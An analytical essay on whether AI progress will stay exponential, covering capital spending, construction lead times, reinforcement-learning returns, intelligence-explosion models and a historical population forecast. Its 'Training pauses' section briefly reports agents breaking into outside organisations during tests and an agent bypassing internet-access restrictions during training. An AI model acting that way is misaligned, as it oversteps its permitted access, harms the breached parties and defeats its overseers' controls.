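An investor can't tell from either number what the improvement is worth. If each step in capability is worth several times as much as the last, exponentially rising costs need not be an obstacle. OpenAI published two graphs in which its compute and its revenue both roughly triple every year, and it attributes the match to an investment loop between them. Ord accepts the numbers but doubts the explanation, because revenue would have to stay almost exactly proportional to compute through changes in training methods, competition and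 customers. He thinks it more likely that revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford. If he is right, the investment loop still works, but only as fast as new customers and new uses appear.

Ord expects scaling to become perhaps half as important to AI progress as it has been since 2020, with appreciable slowing starting in 2027 rather than 2026. He does not predict a halt, and he allows that new ways of using compute may keep arriving in time. The long-run trend would then consist of stacked S-curves, like Moore's law.

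### Spending as a share of the economy

After their first-quarter results, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned about 725 billion dollars of capital spending for 2026, which Tom's Hardware reported as a rise of 77 per cent. Their plans have hardly changed since. At the end of October, Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, put the total at 720 to 740 billion, with third-quarter spending up 84 per cent on the year before. Four more years of 77 per cent growth would give

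725 × 1.77⁴ ≈ 7,100

or 7.1 trillion dollars in 2030. Epoch AI equates one trillion dollars a year with almost 1 per cent of world output and 3 per cent of US output. On that scale, the four companies would be spending about a fifth of today's US output, or 6 to 7 per cent of the world's. If the US economy grew 5 per cent a year in money terms, their spending would exceed all of it in 2034.

The growth rate must therefore fall within a few years, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. Even sustaining it through 2030 looks difficult, because if the equipment lasts five years, that year's purchases would have to earn 1.4 trillion dollars annually just to recover their cost.

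Compute would still grow considerably if spending grew more slowly. The table starts from spending of 725 billion dollars in 2026 and varies how fast it grows. Epoch AI estimated in one analysis that AI chips' performance per dollar improves by about 30 per cent a year, and in another by 49 per cent. Each range in the table covers both estimates.

| Yearly growth in spending | Spending in 2030 | Computing power bought in 2030, relative to 2026 | Doubling time of purchases |
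|---|---|---|---|
| 77% (2026 plans) | $7.1 trillion | 28–48× | 9–10 months |
| 23% (recent growth in operating cash flow) | $1.7 trillion | 7–11× | 14–18 months |
| 5% (in line with GDP) | $0.9 trillion | 3.5–6× | 19–27 months |
| 0% | $0.7 trillion | 3–5× | 21–32 months |

If spending only keeps pace with GDP, purchases of computing power still grow exponentially, but by 37 to 56 per cent a year instead of the current rate of about 150 per cent.

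The 23 per cent figure comes from an Epoch AI estimate that The Next Web (2026) reported in July. It matters because the companies have reached the limit of their own cash. In the first nine months of 2026 the four spent 496.7 billion dollars on property and equipment, while their operations brought in 498 billion, according to a Turkish market report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. A year earlier they had 144 billion left over. In the third quarter alone, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had a combined shortfall of 45 billion and Microsoft had a surplus of 19 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. Together the four were about 27 billion short, in the quarter for which Epoch AI had projected the crossover. The companies lost nearly 900 billion dollars in market value after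 publishing these results.

Analysts already expect somewhat slower growth. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that the large cloud companies could spend up to 1,163 billion dollars in 2027. If that covers the same four companies, their spending would grow by about 60 per cent. But such forecasts have recently been far too low. According to The Next Web, Wall Street's consensus for 2026 rose from about 485 billion dollars in January to 730 billion in July.

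Outside investors have also been willing to pay before the revenue arrives. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly 50 billion dollars of debt funding a construction programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below 9 billion. Lenders committed 34.5 billion of this to buy Google-designed chips, which Anthropic leases for five years. Broadcom, which profits from the chips' sale, agreed to cover most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors still lent 4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5 per cent interest instead of the 5.75 per cent on the largest protected portion.

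Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. That seems right for projects costing tens of billions of dollars, but lenders may not supply trillions, especially since the deals depend on a few financially strong companies taking on part of the risk. Debt can relieve a shortage of cash, but the steel, chips and electricity still have to come out of the economy's total output.

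### Construction time, power and chips

Money also takes longer to turn into compute as projects grow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates how long a developer must wait at different levels of investment:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
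| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to construction time. According to Epoch AI, this slows growth because investors won't commit a thousand times as much money at once. They pay for one expansion, wait to see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next, so longer construction delays each decision.

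The effect on the curve is easy to work out in a simplified version. Let T be the number of years a tenfold increase takes at the start, and let each further tenfold increase add one year. If y is the number of tenfold increases completed after t years, then dy/dt = 1/(T + y), which gives

y = √(T² + 2t) − T

The logarithm of compute eventually grows with the square root of time, so compute grows subexponentially. Epoch AI put the growth of OpenAI's compute stock, measured in dollars, at 2.2 times a year in 2025, which makes T about three. Over ten years, constant growth would multiply the stock roughly 2,000-fold, compared with 240-fold if lead times lengthen. In Epoch AI's own calculation, OpenAI reaches a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2035 instead of 2030.

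The delay of a year per tenfold increase is a rough estimate, and Epoch AI thinks the delay could plausibly be much smaller. The argument also applies to a laboratory's whole stock of compute. Epoch AI expected that developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years by using more of their chips for training.

Spending has since sped up. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* listed OpenAI's compute spending as tripling each year and Anthropic's as quadrupling. Developers have also shortened some delays. xAI finished the first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was typical. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but it now expects Hyperion to be the world's largest site by January 2028, although such sites open in stages. Anthropic's lenders paid for its next expansion before seeing the returns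 on the previous one, whereas the argument assumes that they would wait.

Electricity supply is harder to speed up. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI. Large US power plants have taken two to six years to build, and permits can take longer. Federal environmental reviews averaged about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, though Epoch AI expects them to delay AI projects less in the current political climate.

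Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that a gigawatt of data centre capacity can cost as much as 50 billion dollars, according to The Information. At that price, the 7.1 trillion dollars in the 2030 spending example would buy 142 gigawatts in a single year. That is nearly as much as the 156 gigawatts of total data centre demand that McKinsey, a consulting firm, projects for 2030.

Developers look for sites that already have power. Anthropic's programme uses five data centre projects totalling 1.43 gigawatts, run by several developers who had already secured grid connections, permits and equipment. Working on all five at once saves time, but each project takes a powered site that others could have used. There are small signs that supply is falling behind demand. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by 5 billion dollars in October because other companies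 had delivered data centre capacity late. The cut was less than 3 per cent of the plan.

Chip production faces similar delays. ASML, the Dutch company that makes most of the critical equipment, takes 12 to 18 months to deliver it, and factories need further time to install it and reach good yields. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, produced one to two million H100s in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that a $300 billion investment in compute could require tens or hundreds of millions of chips, far more than existing factories could supply. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, so a memory shortage can delay finished chips even when TSMC has spare capacity.

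So far, chip supply has kept growing. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 per cent more than in the second, and their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were also faster.

The leading laboratories could feel a shortage of chips suddenly, because their compute has been growing faster than the industry's. Epoch AI gives the example of two laboratories that together use 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 per cent within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry. To keep quadrupling, they would need the world's AI spending to more than double every year, starting from perhaps a trillion dollars in 2027.

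### Weaker returns to reinforcement learning

Language models are first trained to predict text, a stage called *pre-training*. Since 2024, developers have added much more *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Models trained this way also benefit from more *inference compute*, the compute they use when answering, because it lets them reason for longer.

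Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) compares the returns to inference compute and reinforcement learning (RL) compute. When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, it published graphs of the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from roughly 20 to 80 per cent, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent takes a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. A later OpenAI graph covering o1 and its successor o3 shows a similar rate, with the score rising from 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase.

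RL nevertheless looked cheap, because it started from almost nothing. Let ρ be the compute spent on RL as a share of the compute spent on pre-training. A tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total training compute by

(1 + 10ρ) / (1 + ρ)

When ρ, the ratio of RL compute to pre-training compute, is 1 per cent, a tenfold increase in RL compute raises total training compute by only 9 per cent. When the two are equal, the same increase raises the total 5.5-fold, and the multiple approaches ten as ρ grows further. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 suggested that the company was using equal amounts by July 2025, and Ord thought other developers were not far behind. He expected RL to bring another jump or two in reasoning ability before further increases in RL compute became expensive.

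He also estimates how much more RL compute would match the jump from one generation of GPT models to the next, which took about 100 times the pre-training compute. Earlier research suggests that about 1,000 times the inference compute gives a similar gain. Since RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, it would take a million times the RL compute. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips, that would mean replacing every chip with five data centres the size of the original.

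The comparison between RL and inference is fairly convincing for the models Ord examined. It also predicts that o3 would match o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, which OpenAI's graphs confirm. The millionfold figure is much less reliable, because it is the product of two rough conversions and holds only if RL methods do not improve. Nearly all the direct evidence on RL comes from one company and one mathematics test.

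How large the gain looks also depends on the measure. If the AIME problems behaved like METR's tasks with β at 1, raising accuracy from 20 to 80 per cent would correspond to a 16-fold longer time horizon, though it would still take 10,000 times the RL compute.

Ord adds in his thread with Tremlett that RL works mainly on tasks that have checkable answers and that companies care enough about to train on. Benchmarks contain many such tasks, so scores may rise faster than the models' usefulness on other tasks. That would hide part of the slowdown he expects.

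### The cost of running the models

If RL becomes too expensive to expand, developers can still let models think for longer. But while a company pays for training once and can spread that cost across all its customers, it pays for inference every time someone uses the model. A model that needs 30 times as many tokens per answer costs roughly 30 times as much to run.

Rising costs could undermine the exponential growth in time horizons. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord points out that METR's graphs leave out what the AI systems cost to run. If horizons triple every year and the cost of a task at the horizon also triples, AI's cost relative to human labour stays the same. If the cost grows faster, the longest tasks an AI can complete will eventually cost more than paying a person to do them. Ord found signs that AI's cost per hour of equivalent human work was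 rising, but he calls the evidence weak because METR's cost data are limited.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached the opposite conclusion by comparing what AI systems and people cost on the same tasks. Across successive frontier models, the ratio of AI cost to human cost at the model's 50 per cent horizon had not risen. The ratio was also no higher for longer tasks than for shorter ones. When Redwood Research capped spending on each task at 1/32 of the human cost, horizons still doubled about every three months. This is better evidence than Ord's noisy trend, and it suggests that the recent growth in horizons didn't come simply from developers spending more on each task.

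Total demand can outrun supply even when each task is cheap. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, an expert explains that ten times as much AI use costs the provider roughly ten times as much, so companies limit how much subscribers can use. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reported in April that Anthropic's paying customers were hitting usage limits and experiencing outages. In May, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

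Such a shortage is a negative feedback, because chips that serve customers cannot train the next model at the same time. But it also raises revenue and chip prices, which encourages more construction. Providers are also learning to do more with the same hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which the world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute provided nearly 1.8 times as much capacity as before.

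### Training pauses

Greater capability can also slow progress by making AI systems harder to control. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI then spent two weeks without RL training of models meant for deployment and delayed its largest planned RL run until 28 August. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company paused its riskier RL training for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on internet access during training. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

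Short pauses have little effect on a yearly growth rate. If a developer's training compute grows fivefold a year, losing two weeks of growth would reduce that to 4.7-fold, and losing three months every year would reduce it to 3.3-fold. These figures overstate the effect, because new chips keep arriving during a pause and the developer can use them for a larger run afterwards. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly 10 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 3 billion in the first, despite its pause.

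If pauses took up the same share of every year, growth would be slower but still exponential. Pauses would make growth subexponential only if they became longer or more frequent as models became more capable. The events of 2026 make that plausible, since more capable agents can do more damage and safeguards take time to develop. But one developer's pause slows progress at the industry's frontier only if its competitors also pause or are already far behind.

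### Limits that came later than expected

Predictions that AI is about to reach its limits have a poor record. In May 2023, *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* (Hartmann, 2023) argued that AI would "quite soon" run into limits on compute, algorithms and data. It cited the end of Moore's law, which most forecasters then expected by around 2025. Yet the largest known training run grew about 25-fold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Grok 4 in July 2025, mostly because companies bought more chips and ran them for longer. Hartmann was right that a single constraint is enough to end exponential growth. But we can't tell when a limit will be reached just from knowing that it exists, and companies had strong reasons to find ways around the limits he named.

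The spending limit is somewhat different, because simple arithmetic gives it an approximate date. A company can replace a scarce chip with another design, or a slow grid connection with its own generators, but it can't spend a growing share of world output forever. Physical supply may allow more growth than budgets do. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would likely be feasible by the end of the decade, if developers were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. That is 400 times Grok 4's training compute, but reaching it during 2030 would take only three- to fourfold growth a year, so even this optimistic estimate allows for some slowing.

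A slowdown in spending would also slow the growth of the compute stock only gradually. Suppose the world's stock has just tripled in a year, from 1 unit to 3, because buyers added 2 units. If spending then stays flat while chips improve by 49 per cent a year, buyers add about 3 units in the first year, 4.4 in the second and 6.6 in the third. The stock nearly doubles in the first year, then grows by 74 and 64 per cent, and its growth rate continues to fall towards 49 per cent. For compute to level off like a logistic curve, chips would have to stop improving as well.

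## The view that AI-driven research will make growth faster than exponential

Slower growth in compute would matter less if AI systems took over the research that improves AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

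People who expect faster-than-exponential growth can accept that compute is getting more expensive and ideas are getting harder to find. They argue that AI systems doing research could overcome both problems, because each improvement in AI would add to the researchers working on the next.

Some people at the leading laboratories think this could happen soon. In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) sees a more than 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement. He writes that he came to this view reluctantly. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that leading AI companies both hope and fear that handing research over to AI will radically speed up progress. He cites a discussion between Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who run Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

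Even well-informed sceptics take the possibility seriously. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), two researchers estimate the probability that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, puts it above 50 per cent. Ege Erdil, who helped correct the Chinchilla scaling law, puts it at about 20 per cent, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

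### A jump in research and a lasting acceleration

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make a detailed case for this view in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They ask what would happen if AI systems could do every task in AI research while the stock of chips stayed fixed.

The immediate effect would be far more researchers. Training a model takes much more compute than running one copy of it, so the same chips can afterwards run a great many copies. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the compute for a frontier training run could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and that the number would rise to many millions within a few years. The first such systems might need thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few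 thousand people. But they would become more efficient as the software improved. Forethought thought software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and its rough guess was that it would start doubling every month or two.

A jump like this raises the growth rate once, and the rate can fall again as the easy improvements run out. Growth is superexponential only if its rate keeps rising, which requires each improvement to strengthen the research force enough to find the next one in less time.

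Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the second doubling takes 6 papers and the third takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second and third take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Each takes three quarters as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months.

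Ideas get harder to find in both versions. The number of researchers doubles each time, so progress speeds up if the next doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last one, and slows down if it takes more than twice as many.

### Whether AI research is like mathematics

All this assumes that AI systems can learn to do research. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that recent progress in mathematics shows how they will learn to. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but he now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

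Patel writes that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In 2024 they could barely solve high-school competition problems, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He says that by autumn 2026 a model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions, in 88 hours. Patel thinks this progress was fast because a computer can check the answers, which lets a model practise on thousands of problems and learn from what worked. AI research offers similar feedback, since developers can measure whether a change lowers a model's loss or makes training cheaper.

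Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI developers need this less than mathematicians, who want to understand why something is true. Developers mostly want to know which method works. Testing thousands of small ideas might add little to mathematical understanding, but it could improve AI a great deal. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which was published in 2017. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have put its parts together two years earlier.

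Another critic, Cindy Wu, points out that choosing what to measure is most of the work, because a model can raise its score on a poor measure without becoming more capable. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) suggests several measures that would be hard to game. Developers could test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He also argues that better learning methods tend to help across many kinds of task. Researchers built the transformer for translation, for example, but it also works for images. An AI system that was good only at AI research could therefore produce successors that are good at many other things.

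The comparison with mathematics is weakest when it comes to checking results. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but testing a new training method takes a training run, and a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. The need for training runs also limits what fast AI researchers can achieve. The blog Noahpinion quotes Patel's estimate that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work a week as a person, because it thinks ten times as fast and never stops. A full week has 4.2 times as many hours as a 40-hour working week, which gives a factor of 42, so the estimate is roughly right for thinking and writing code. But thinking faster wouldn't shorten an experiment that needs a week of computing.

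AI already seems to be speeding up AI research. According to Patel, METR attributed most of a recent doubling in Anthropic's pace on well-defined tasks to the company's use of AI. At OpenAI, use of coding agents among the tenth of researchers who use AI most rose from about $1,000 worth a day to over $7,000 during the summer of 2026. These figures show how much the researchers value the agents, but not how much faster they make progress.

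### Three loops with different delays

Better software is only one way for AI to improve AI. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops and gives rough odds that each could sustain accelerating progress alone once AI does all the work in it. The last column shows how much each loop could multiply effective compute before reaching physical limits.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Room for growth |
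|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, training data and the tools around a model | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | Takes over research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to adapt factories and produce the new chips | 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories, using robots | Years to build a factory | 80% | 10^5 with energy captured on Earth |

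Forethought expects AI to automate the software loop first. The work happens entirely on computers, and AI laboratories can record their own researchers to produce training data. Chip research will probably take longer because much of its knowledge passes from one specialist to another and many experiments are physical. Chip production needs advanced robots, which have improved slowly.

The slowest loop, in which robots build more robots, is also the most likely to accelerate. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots, doubling their number doubles the rate at which new ones are built, so growth is exponential. Any improvement in the robots' design would make growth faster than exponential, unless raw materials became scarce fast enough to cancel the gain. The software loop could complete a cycle within months, but it has to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. Forethought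 puts the chance of acceleration at 75 per cent for software and chip technology together, and at 90 per cent for all three loops. If the software loop could not accelerate on its own, the explosion might come years later, after a long industrial expansion.

Forethought considers three scenarios plausible. In the first, the software loop multiplies effective compute at least a millionfold within months and speeds up the two chip loops. In the second, the software loop stalls after a thousandfold gain, and progress is slower until the chip loops speed up. In the third, acceleration begins only once AI has automated all three loops, starting from roughly the pace of progress in 2020–2024.

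These figures are judgements and leave out regulation and conflict. How much software can improve is especially uncertain. Forethought assumes that the first AI system to match top human experts will take 10^29 FLOP to train, about 100,000 times what it estimates a human brain uses to learn. It guesses that software could eventually become ten million times as efficient as the brain.

The loops can also begin before AI automates every step in them. Genewein and colleagues think AI systems are plausibly already helping create better training data for their successors.

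### The research equation when AI does the research

The equation for the production of ideas can show when the software loop accelerates. In its original form,

dA/dt = c × E^λ × A^(1−β)

research effort E comes from outside. Suppose AI now does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, so E is proportional to A. Substituting A for E and absorbing the constant into c gives

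dA/dt = c × A^λ × A^(1−β) = c × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

g_A = c × A^(λ−β)

This is the general feedback equation with p equal to λ − β. Progress now has two opposite effects on the growth rate. It adds researchers, which raises the rate with a strength of λ, and uses up easy ideas, which lowers it with a strength of β. The returns to research, r = λ/β, show which effect is stronger. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β.)

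If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as A does. Integrating the equation gives

A = A₀ × (1 − (λ−β) × g₀ × t)^(−1/(λ−β))

where A₀ is the starting level and g₀ is the starting growth rate. The expression in the outer brackets shrinks to zero at t = 1/((λ−β) × g₀), and A becomes infinite. This is hyperbolic growth.

If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays at g₀ and growth is exponential. Only a coincidence would make r exactly 1, but Forethought points out that people could keep growth close to exponential anyway. They might restrict AI research when progress seemed too fast and relax the limits when it seemed too slow, much as governments tightened and loosened COVID restrictions.

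If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, so growth is subexponential. A eventually grows in proportion to t^(1/(β−λ)), which still curves upward on a linear scale if β − λ is below 1.

The table shows what happens when β is 1 and A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year.

| Returns to research (r) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
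| 0.8 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 12.6 | 23 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| 1.2 | 3.5 | 18 | 217 | 38,000 |

With r at 1.2, the formula reaches infinity after about four and a half years. But after one year, A is only 28 per cent higher than with r at 0.8, so a small error in measuring efficiency could hide which curve AI was following until the two were far apart.

Progress can be fast even while it is slowing down. Forethought considers an r of 0.7 with a first doubling that takes one month. Each doubling then takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but the first five still take only 300 days in total and produce about a 30-fold gain. If r is 3 instead, each doubling takes only 63 per cent as long as the last, so the second takes 19 days and the fifth less than five.

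Growing compute adds to these effects. If the stock of chips, C, keeps growing, the number of AI researchers is proportional to C × A, and research effort grows at the rate g_C + g_A. For r below 1, efficiency growth then settles where g_A = r × (g_C + g_A), or

g_A = r / (1 − r) × g_C

With r at 0.5, efficiency grows as fast as compute, and with r at 0.8, it doubles four times as often. Growth eventually settles at a constant exponential rate, but this could take several years. If efficiency starts out growing more slowly than that, its growth rate rises in the meantime, which would look superexponential even though r is below 1.

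The equation leaves out two things that could change the result in opposite directions. Ord points out that it models an explosion in the amount of AI labour but no increase in the researchers' intelligence, so progress could be faster than it predicts. It also assumes that research needs only labour, but a shortage of compute for experiments would weaken the feedback. Forethought's best guess for r with a fixed stock of chips runs from 0.5 to 2, which includes all three cases. Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

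### Why no real process follows the formula to the end

The hyperbolic formula can be used without believing that efficiency will become infinite. In the worked example with r at 1.2, efficiency passes a trillion times its starting level about a week before the formula reaches infinity. Forethought estimates that software can improve by only that much in total. The formula could therefore be accurate for the first four years and still fail at the end. As Ord puts it, a hyperbola can describe part of a process well, just as an exponential often describes the early part of an S-curve.

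But the formula is likely to fail well before the last week, because it assumes every improvement immediately helps find the next one. In practice, AI researchers have to discover and test an improvement, and often train a new model, before they can benefit from it. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the *generation time*.

If the generation time stays fixed, growth can't reach infinity by any date, because only a finite number of generations fit in before then and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be extremely fast. If each generation adds A² to A, then A grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 in four generations. The continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², gives a hyperbola that does reach infinity in a finite time.

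Ord proves that growth in separate steps reaches infinity at a finite date only if the steps shorten quickly enough for their total time to be finite and the improvements add up without limit. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, gave an example in 1985 that meets both conditions. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI running on those computers takes over the work of improving them. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after takes half a year, and so on, for a total of four years. Steps lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, don't shorten quickly enough, because their sum has no limit.

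It seems very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some changes, such as rewriting the instructions given to a model, take seconds, but Ord expects their gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Forethought argues that developers could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten training. For instance, they could use a 30-fold gain to cut training time to a third and put the remaining tenfold gain toward a larger model. This could speed up progress a great deal, but training time would eventually reach a minimum.

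A minimum doubling time greatly changes the toy model's outcome. The model's first three doublings took 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the fourth would take less than one. If no doubling can take less than a month, efficiency has grown 64-fold after eight months, when the original model reaches infinity, and about a thousandfold after a year. That is still much faster than today's progress, but from the fourth doubling on, growth is exponential, with a doubling every month.

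### From superexponential to exponential to logistic

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could therefore go through several phases. At first, growth is exponential at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and growth becomes superexponential. Once generation times are close to their minimum, growth settles into a much faster exponential. Finally, AI approaches a ceiling and growth levels off, as in a logistic curve.

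The third phase depends on each generation improving AI by a constant percentage. If each generation added only a constant amount, growth would become linear once generation times stopped falling. Ord finds the exponential version plausible but doesn't claim to have shown that it will happen.

The ceiling could be far below the limits of intelligence. Neural networks may be much less efficient than the best possible design, and AI may lack training data for skills that people rarely write down. Progress could also stall early if the first AIs to do research can't fix their own weaknesses.

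Forethought guesses that, at top speed, effective compute could conceivably double every day, about 100 times as fast as in recent years. It notes that fruit flies can double their numbers, and with them their total brainpower, within days. This shows that biological computing power can grow that quickly, but it is little evidence of how fast anyone could build chips.

A rising growth rate therefore does not prove that growth is hyperbolic. If a measure of AI grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than exponential but finite at every date.

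Some measures can also reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. METR's time horizon would become infinite if a model never failed at the kind of task METR tests, however long the task. Such a model might still be poor at learning new skills or coming up with original ideas. Conversely, AI could transform the world without changing the shape of the curve. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and then sped it up no further, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old pace.

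### The forecast of infinite population in 2026

Patel published his essay about superintelligence on 13 November 2026. By coincidence, a famous hyperbolic forecast had predicted that world population would become infinite on that day. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, based it on 24 estimates of population from the previous two thousand years. The formula was essentially

N = C / (2026.87 − t)

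where N is the population, t is the year and C is about 180 billion. According to *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*, it matched the data up to 1958 extremely well. The exact day was mostly a joke, and Time reported at the time that the forecast assumed no large disasters and an unlimited supply of food.

The fit wasn't a fluke of poor data. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, used records from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that growth was exponential at first, gradually sped up and became hyperbolic around 1700. His curve reaches infinity in 2030. The forecast also did well for decades after its publication:

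| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6 |
| 2011 | 12 | 7 |
| 2022 | 45 | 8 |

Umpleby titled a 1987 article on the forecast *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, population was still slightly ahead of the formula in 1994. It fell behind within a few years. By then the growth rate had been falling for decades, from a peak of 2.1 per cent a year in 1968, whereas under the formula it should have kept rising. Anyone who compared only population size with the formula would have noticed the problem about 30 years late.

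The hyperbola came from a feedback loop much like the one in AI research. More people produced more inventions, which made it possible to feed more people. *1960* (Alexander, 2019) argues that the loop broke when population growth slowed and new wealth stopped producing more potential inventors. The physics blog post *End of the world in 2026?* argues instead that the formula failed because it included no limit on resources. Falling birth rates are a better explanation, because growth slowed while farming and medicine were still improving.

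The formula would have failed soon anyway, because people take decades to grow up and have children. It requires each doubling to take half of the time that remains, so after 1960 the doublings would have taken 33 years, then 17, then 8. In the version of his essay reprinted in Slate Star Codex Abridged, Alexander puts the limit at about one doubling per generation, even in ideal conditions.

Alexander suggests that AI could restart the old loop, because money can buy AI researchers directly. A developer can copy a trained model almost at once, so adding researchers no longer requires waiting for children to grow up. The loop still depends on people choosing to continue it, as population growth did. A developer can use its chips to serve customers instead of running AI researchers, or pause training when its models become hard to control.

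## Whether training data can keep up with compute

AI models have so far learned mostly from text that people wrote and put online, and the supply of that text doesn't grow faster when a laboratory buys more chips or hires more AI researchers. If developers run short of text, each increase in compute will produce less progress. They could avoid the shortage by having AI systems produce training data, so that more compute would also mean more data.

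### How much data growing compute requires

Under the corrected scaling law, developers make the best use of compute when they train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Setting the number of parameters, N, to D/20 in the formula for training compute, C = 6 × N × D, and solving for the number of tokens, D, gives

D = √(20 × C / 6)

Data therefore has to grow as the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, training sets have to grow about 2.2-fold, so compute doubles every five months and data every ten. For Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the formula gives a training set of 41 trillion tokens, or 29 trillion if xAI spent half the compute on reinforcement learning.

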